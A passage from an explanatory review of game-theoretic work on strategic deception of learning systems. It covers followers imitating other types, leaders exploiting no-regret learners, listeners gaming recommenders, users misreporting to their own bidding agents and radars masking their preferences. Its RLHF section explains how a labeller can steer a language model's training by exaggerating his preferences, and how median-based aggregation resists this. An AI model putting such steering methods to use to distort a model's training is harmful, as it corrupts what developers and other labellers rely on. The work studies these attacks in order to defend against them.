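To pass for a follower with a job of size 1.4, he has to add about 0.18 to his work in every round. If he has to imitate one size throughout, 1.4 is his best choice. Imitating it lowers his cost from 0.31 to 0.25 and raises hers from 0.46 to 0.55. Claiming a larger job would take so much extra work that he would lose more than he gained.

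The paper gives him a budget C for the expected total of his squared distortions over T rounds, weighted as in his cost. In the worst case over job sizes, the leader's regret is of order

max( log T, min(C, T) )

Even with no manipulation, the leader would have regret of order log T, because the squared error of an average of t noisy observations falls like 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T over T rounds.

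The part that depends on C comes from imitation. Suppose the leader's learning rule is accurate for two jobs whose sizes differ slightly. A follower with the smaller job can add the same amount to his work in every round and produce exactly the observations she would get from the larger one. She then overestimates his job by the difference. His budget lets him sustain a difference of order √(C/T), so her squared error is of order C/T per round and C in total. She can avoid this only by being less accurate for one of the two sizes.

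The leader can achieve the best possible order of regret by correcting each observation for the effect of her own estimate, averaging the results and keeping the average within the range of possible sizes. She doesn't need to know C. The lower bound on regret still holds if the follower is imperfectly rational and his total cost exceeds the minimum by up to the order of √(T·min(C, T)).

The result assumes that the leader announces how she will learn, that the follower sees each new estimate before he acts, and that she can change only her estimate, not the rest of her rule. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a different rule could make lying less attractive, as the defender's policy did in the poaching game. If C grows in proportion to T, the leader keeps losing at a constant rate, as the seller does against an undiscounted buyer.

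In the paper's example of manipulation that helps the leader, the benefit is tiny. Her poor learning rule estimates the size at about 0.46 when it is actually 1. A small manipulation budget moves the estimate to 0.48, which lowers her regret per round from 0.1461 to 0.1457. A budget about 30 times as large raises her regret to 0.155, and with β = 2 manipulation hurts her from the start.

### When both players choose how to learn

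In these models, the leader announces her learning method and the follower responds to it. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, the two players instead choose their algorithms at the same time, and neither discounts later rounds.

If one player knows the game exactly, there is always an equilibrium in which he gets his Stackelberg payoff. He plays his best commitment in every round, and the other player learns to respond to it.

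The less informed player can't always get the payoff from her best commitment. The proof uses two equally likely games in which her own payoffs are identical, so she can't use them to work out which game she is in. Her best commitment leads to different outcomes in the two games, but the informed player prefers the game 1 outcome in both. If she always got her best outcome, he could do better in game 2 by acting as if it were game 1. So algorithms that give her that payoff can't be an equilibrium. This holds even if she starts with a signal about the game that is almost always right, as long as it isn't perfect.

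In some equilibria the leader does learn which game she is playing from the commitment the follower keeps making, but by then she is only responding to it. If she learned the game from an outside source that became more accurate over time, she could get her full payoff. This gives a defender a reason to survey black-market prices as well as record attacks.

The less informed player can have the advantage if neither player knows the game exactly. In one example, her payoffs differ between the two possible games, so she knows which one she is in after a single round. The other player's payoffs are the same in both, so he learns nothing from them.

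### A leader who exploits a learning follower

A follower who learns can also be misled. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews earlier results showing that, against some no-regret learners, a leader can earn more than her best commitment would give her. The following game shows how, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
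| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The leader can earn something only if the follower plays Right while she plays Down. But he prefers Middle to Right whenever she plays Down more than half the time, so her best commitment is worth 0.

Suppose he instead plays whichever column would have earned him the most so far. She plays Up for 100 rounds, and he plays Left. By then, Left would have earned him 10, Right 0 and Middle −100. She then plays Down for 100 rounds. Left falls behind Right after about ten rounds, but Middle takes all 100 to catch up with Right, so he plays Right for about 90 rounds. She earns 90, an average of 0.45 per round over the 200 rounds.

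The follower has no regret in the usual sense, because the best single column would also have earned him 0. But he does have swap regret, which measures how much more he would have earned by replacing one action with another every time he used it. Playing Middle every time he played Right would have earned him about 90 more. Hartline reports that the leader can't get more than her Stackelberg payoff against an algorithm with no swap regret.

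Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a follower who uses UCB, a common algorithm that picks the action with the highest average payoff so far plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. The leader first gives him high payoffs for one action, then switches to a strategy that exploits his preference for it. The action's average payoff falls slowly because it includes the earlier high payoffs. They prove that the leader gets more than her SSE payoff if her gains during this lag exceed what she gave up in the first phase.

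This requires a suitable game and a leader who knows both players' payoffs and can see the follower's averages. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, the leader gained slightly on average in security games but lost in random games with ten actions each. In a game built to meet the proof's conditions, she gained about 55,000 over 200,000 rounds, provided she returned to her SSE strategy when he noticed. When the follower used a test for sudden changes in his payoffs, he escaped after three rounds, and she earned 527 less than she would have from honest commitment.

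## People who know that their preferences are being learned

Companies learn what people want much as a leader learns a follower's payoffs. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's payoffs, usually called the reward function, by finding the payoffs that would make the person's actions the best ones available. In preference learning, people choose between pairs of options, and the program fits the payoffs that make their choices most likely. Developers use preference learning to train language models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

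If the company is the leader and the person is the follower, two points from the earlier cases still apply. The company acts on the preferences it infers, so a person who changes the inference changes what he gets. And as long as he answers according to one false set of preferences, the company can't tell from his answers alone that he is faking.

Other parts may not carry over. The poacher's gain was the defender's loss, but a listener and a music service both want the listener to hear songs he likes. The follower knew the leader's payoffs or could work them out, while most people can only guess what a recommendation algorithm maximises. The poacher had to give something up to make false attacks, but clicking a like button takes almost no effort. And a company often pools many people's answers into one model, so each person has little influence over it.

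### Listeners who shape their recommendations

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. They built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They analysed data from 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs.

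The player chose songs at random whatever the participants did, so only the instructions differed. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more to listening time. They told the rest nothing new.

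Someone who simply reacts to the songs would behave the same way in every group. In Cen and colleagues' model, a strategic listener's behaviour depends on how he thinks the algorithm works and on whether he expects later recommendations, just as a follower lies only if he cares about later rounds. Both kinds of instruction made a difference:

| Participants | Compared with | Difference in likes and dislikes per person |
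|---|---|---|
| Told that likes count more | Told nothing new | +2.9 |
| Told that listening time counts more | Told nothing new | −3.0 |
| Promised personal recommendations | Not promised any | +3.6 |

Participants who thought likes counted more used the two buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those who thought listening time counted more. Participants who expected recommendations also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if to rate as many as possible. People over 35 adjusted their behaviour as well as younger ones. The promise of recommendations had a larger effect on frequent users of music services, who had more to gain from good recommendations.

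People who hear that likes matter may click more just because they think the researchers want them to. Cen and colleagues reply that participants who heard about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions never mentioned the buttons. But those participants could also have been concentrating on something else. The objection applies less to the effect of promising recommendations, because the promise didn't point to any particular behaviour. However, the researchers had expected the promise to strengthen the effect of the other instructions, and they found no strong evidence that it did.

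The experiment shows that people adapt to a learner, but not that they misrepresent their tastes, since someone who clicks "like" more often may only be expressing his real tastes more clearly. The evidence of misrepresentation comes from a survey afterwards. One participant hated a particular Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk, explaining that "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others said that they avoid liking songs they enjoy, browse privately or keep several accounts. Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times. On average it classified 47% of participants as clearly strategic, but this figure is rough because the standard deviation across runs was 19 percentage points.

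The researchers also didn't measure whether strategic listeners get better recommendations, but they point out that such listeners could mislead a company. If people click "like" more often under a new algorithm, the company will probably conclude that they prefer it, even though they may be trying to correct it.

A person loses more by lying about his preferences when the learner infers them from choices he cares about. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a regulator who offers each person an incentive to choose a more sustainable option and estimates the person's type from his choices. The person can imitate another type to change later offers, but he then bears a "cost of manipulation" because he makes choices that go against his real preferences, like the buyer who refuses good prices.

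### One labeller among three

RLHF depends on labellers, people who compare pairs of answers from a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies labellers who give false comparisons to steer the model towards what they want. Each answer has a score on several features, and a labeller's payoff is a weighted sum of the scores. He chooses between two answers according to the quantal response formula with λ = 1, so the more strongly he prefers an answer, the more consistently he chooses it. The developer estimates each labeller's weights, then looks for the behaviour with the highest average payoff.

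Suppose the developer can set the formality and the length of a chatbot's answers independently, each from −1 to 1. Three labellers have these weights:

| | Formality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeller A** | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Labeller B** | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Labeller C** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Mean** | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| **Median** | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The mean weight on each feature is positive, so the developer sets both features to 1. Labeller A would prefer informal answers, and he can get them by choosing as if his weight on formality were −0.8. He only has to choose informal answers more consistently. Given two equally long answers, one as formal as possible and the other as informal as possible, his true weight would lead him to pick the informal one 60% of the time. He now picks it 83% of the time. The mean weight on formality falls to −0.03, so the developer makes the answers informal.

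The median of −0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 is still 0.3, so a developer who uses medians would keep the answers formal. A's true weight was already the lowest, so faking a lower one can't change the median, and faking a higher one could only work against him.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A exaggerates, developer uses the mean | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.07 |
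| A exaggerates, developer uses the median | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Using the median can lower the average payoff when strong preferences are real. If A's true weight on formality were −0.8, informal answers would give an average payoff of 0.27 and formal ones 0.2, but the median would still lead to formal ones. The developer can't make an exception for a sincere A, because an exaggerating A would respond the same way.

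A labeller can do much more damage in the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct. One answer has everything the other labellers want. Another gives the lying labeller a tiny payoff and scores very highly on a feature that nobody cares about. He claims to care about that feature as strongly as the model allows, so the developer chooses the second answer and the others lose almost everything. This works because the others' preferences are so weak that his claim outweighs all of them combined. It would fail if a few of the others had strong preferences.

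Labellers can still gain by misreporting their preferences when the developer maximises the payoff of the worst-off labeller instead of the average. In another of the paper's examples, two labellers each get 1/2 from the first answer. If one of them falsely claims that this answer is worth nothing to him, the developer switches to a second answer, which gives the labeller who lied 3/4 and the other 3/8.

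### What it costs to rule out lying

A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is the many-person counterpart of an incentive-compatible policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average payoff, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats the method as a voting rule. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible outcomes that nobody can manipulate must always follow one fixed voter. That voter's favourite answer may be worthless to everyone else, while his second choice is almost as good for him and is everyone else's favourite. With ten labellers, the method then produces a total payoff of 1 when it could have produced almost 10. The alternative is a rule that only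 chooses between two fixed answers, and perhaps nobody wants either. Choosing at random among rules of these two kinds doesn't improve the bound.

The impossibility result does not apply if the developer can set each feature independently, because each feature is then a separate choice between two extremes and a labeller cares only which one is chosen. In practice, a developer may be unable to make answers more formal without also making them longer, and the result can then apply again.

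Real labellers don't report their weights, so Kleine Buening and colleagues have to estimate them from noisy comparisons. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights by maximum likelihood (the weights that make his choices most probable), and find a region around the estimate that very probably contains the weights behind those choices.
2. Compute the median weight on each feature for every combination of weights that the regions allow.
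3. Rate each way the model could behave by its worst payoff over all these medians, and choose the behaviour with the best rating.

The median rule is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can flip the sign of a median and a labeller may gain by misreporting to counteract such errors. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, his gain from lying is at most of order κ·√(d/n), where κ measures how well his comparisons cover everything the model could be trained to do. The developer needs data about all possible behaviours because a lie might lead to any of them, whereas ordinary guarantees require good data only about the best behaviour.

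If the labellers are honest, or play a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the average payoff falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

where the second term also has a factor for how well the data cover the best behaviour. The first term is the price of using a median, and the second comes from estimation. With 100 labellers instead of 10, each of them has to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

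The first term shrinks as k grows because the proof assumes that the median of a large group is close to its mean. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically around the mean, but not in general. Suppose a third of a large population has weight −0.8 on formality, a third 0.3 and a third 0.4. The median stays at about 0.3 however many labellers the developer hires, while the mean is −0.03. The algorithm would keep producing formal answers even though informal ones have a higher average payoff.

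The guarantee also covers only one labeller acting alone. Someone who can open several accounts, like the users Chen and colleagues had in mind, counts several times in the median. Delay deterred impatient buyers, but it wouldn't deter labellers. A labeller loses nothing at the time he makes a false comparison, so even a small and distant gain can tempt him.

All of this is theory, and the paper doesn't test whether labellers lie. The theory assumes that labellers care how the finished model behaves. A paid worker who will never use the model may not care, but an activist who wants it to repeat his views clearly does. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention the activist's motive only as a possibility.

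### Lying to a program that works for you

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a person often has reason to mislead a program whose only purpose is to serve him, if it plays against other people's programs. In the paper's model, each user enters his payoffs into a learning agent, such as the software that bids for an advertiser. The agents then play the same game repeatedly, using no-regret algorithms. In the games the paper studies, average play approaches the equilibrium of the game with the payoffs that the users entered.

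The game with rows Up and Down shows what a user can gain by lying to his own agent. If both users are honest, their agents settle on Up and Left, and the row player gets 2. Suppose he tells his agent that Down against Left pays 101 instead of 1. The declared game has a single equilibrium, in which his agent plays each row half the time and the other agent plays Left only 1% of the time. His true payoff is then 3.48, almost the 3.5 he would get by committing first. The lie has made him the leader, because his agent plays Down far more often than his real payoffs justify and the other agent adapts to that.

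Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player gains by misreporting his preferences to his agent if he has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does), committing first would give him a different outcome from the ordinary equilibrium, and he can misreport by enough.

The second example is von Stackelberg's model of competition between two firms. Each firm has a true cost of 1/2 per unit and chooses how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus total output. Each owner tells his agent a cost.

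| Costs they report | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.028, 0.028 |
| 3/8, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/8 | 0.625 | 0.031, 0.016 |
| 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5, 1/5 | 0.600 | 0.020, 0.020 |

In the second row, the first owner understates his cost, so his agent produces too much and the other agent cuts back. The outputs are exactly the same as when one firm fixes its output in advance and its rival reacts. But the second owner can lie too. When both choose their best lies, they end up in the third row, where both earn less than if they had been honest and only their customers benefit.

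In this kind of competition, honest reports are an equilibrium only if at least one firm would produce nothing anyway or both have zero costs. In games like matching pennies, each user can gain by lying alone, but if both lie as well as they can, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that the usual advice for auctions is reversed when agents bid for users. Users gain by misreporting to their agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is normally the best strategy. They prefer to report honestly in first-price auctions, where the winner pays his own bid.

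Kolumbus and Nisan use proofs and simulations to work out what users could gain, but they don't study people who use such agents. A user would need to understand both his own agent and his rival's to find the right lie.

### Hiding preferences instead of faking them

Someone may simply want to keep an observer from learning his preferences. Vikram Krishnamurthy's group at Cornell has studied this problem for radars. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that an adversary who knows a radar's payoffs can predict what it will do and jam it.

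The observer in this work uses Afriat's theorem, a result from economics. Given a list of budgets and the purchases someone made under them, the theorem gives all the payoff functions that could explain those purchases. For a radar, the target's movements correspond to prices, and the radar's settings correspond to purchases.

A shopper has 1 to spend each day on two goods, and his payoff is the product of the amounts he buys. On Monday the goods cost 1 and 0.5, and on Tuesday 0.5 and 1. His best purchases are (0.5, 1) on Monday and (1, 0.5) on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost 1.25 on the other day, so his purchases fit his true payoffs by a wide margin of 0.25. He can mask his payoffs by buying (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) instead. Each basket would then have cost 1.10 on the other day, which cuts the margin to 0.10, and he loses no more than if he had 2% less money. To remove the margin,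 he would have to buy the same basket on both days, which would be like having 6% less money.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, apply this idea to a radar. The radar departs from its best settings just enough that its true payoffs barely pass the observer's test. When the observer's measurements are noisy, the radar chooses the departures that most increase the error rate of the observer's detector, within a limit on lost performance. In their simulations, a small loss of performance largely hid the radar's strategy. In their related paper, *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the radar hides its budget instead of its payoffs, and it has to exceed that budget by more to hide it more thoroughly.

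A radar uses masking only to make the observer's estimate poor, whereas a follower uses imitative deception to obtain a particular commitment from the leader. The observer also doesn't suspect deception. Pattanayak and colleagues say that a Stackelberg game with the adversary as leader would be more general, but they leave it to future work, so they don't know how well masking would work against an observer who expects it.

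They suggest that the method applies to inverse reinforcement learning in general. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) considers a user who gives a program a reward function that represents his preferences. The program has to act on those preferences while hiding them from anyone who watches. The Cen survey suggests that some people try to hide their preferences without such a program, by browsing privately or playing music they dislike, though whether they can succeed is a separate question.

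### Departing from one's best behaviour in order to teach

A person can also act against his immediate interest to help the learner. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's payoff but only the human knows what it is.

In their example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot sees them and makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumes the human simply makes what he values most. If he makes two paperclips, the robot estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. If he makes one of each, it concludes he is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

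Suppose his θ is actually 0.52:

| He makes | Worth to him | The robot makes | Worth to him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making two paperclips is his best action in isolation, but he does better overall by making one of each, because he gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. This has the form of imitative deception, since he acts as someone with θ = 0.5 would and the robot learns the wrong value. But they share the same payoff, so the robot gains as much as he does.

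The two cases also differ in what happens when the learner knows what the other player is doing. A defender who discovers that type A is pretending to be type B changes her patrols, and the lie stops working. A robot that knows the human is teaching concludes from his choice of one of each that θ is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Making 50 of each is still its best choice, so the human has no reason to hide that he is teaching.

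Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating expert behaviour is, in general, not the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert. In their simulated navigation task, a demonstrator who went straight to the best location taught the robot where that location was and little else, while one who visited both good locations gave it a better picture of the payoffs. They conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour to communicate. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that well-chosen demonstrations greatly sped up learning in a driving simulator.

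The teachers in both simulations were algorithms. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a person may find it easier to do a task well than to teach it well, because a teacher also has to consider how the robot learns. People do try to teach, at least in simple cases, as the music listeners did. The participant who gave a thumbs-up to a hated song was teaching the algorithm to play more punk, but a service that treated the click as a sign of liking the song would also learn to play it again.
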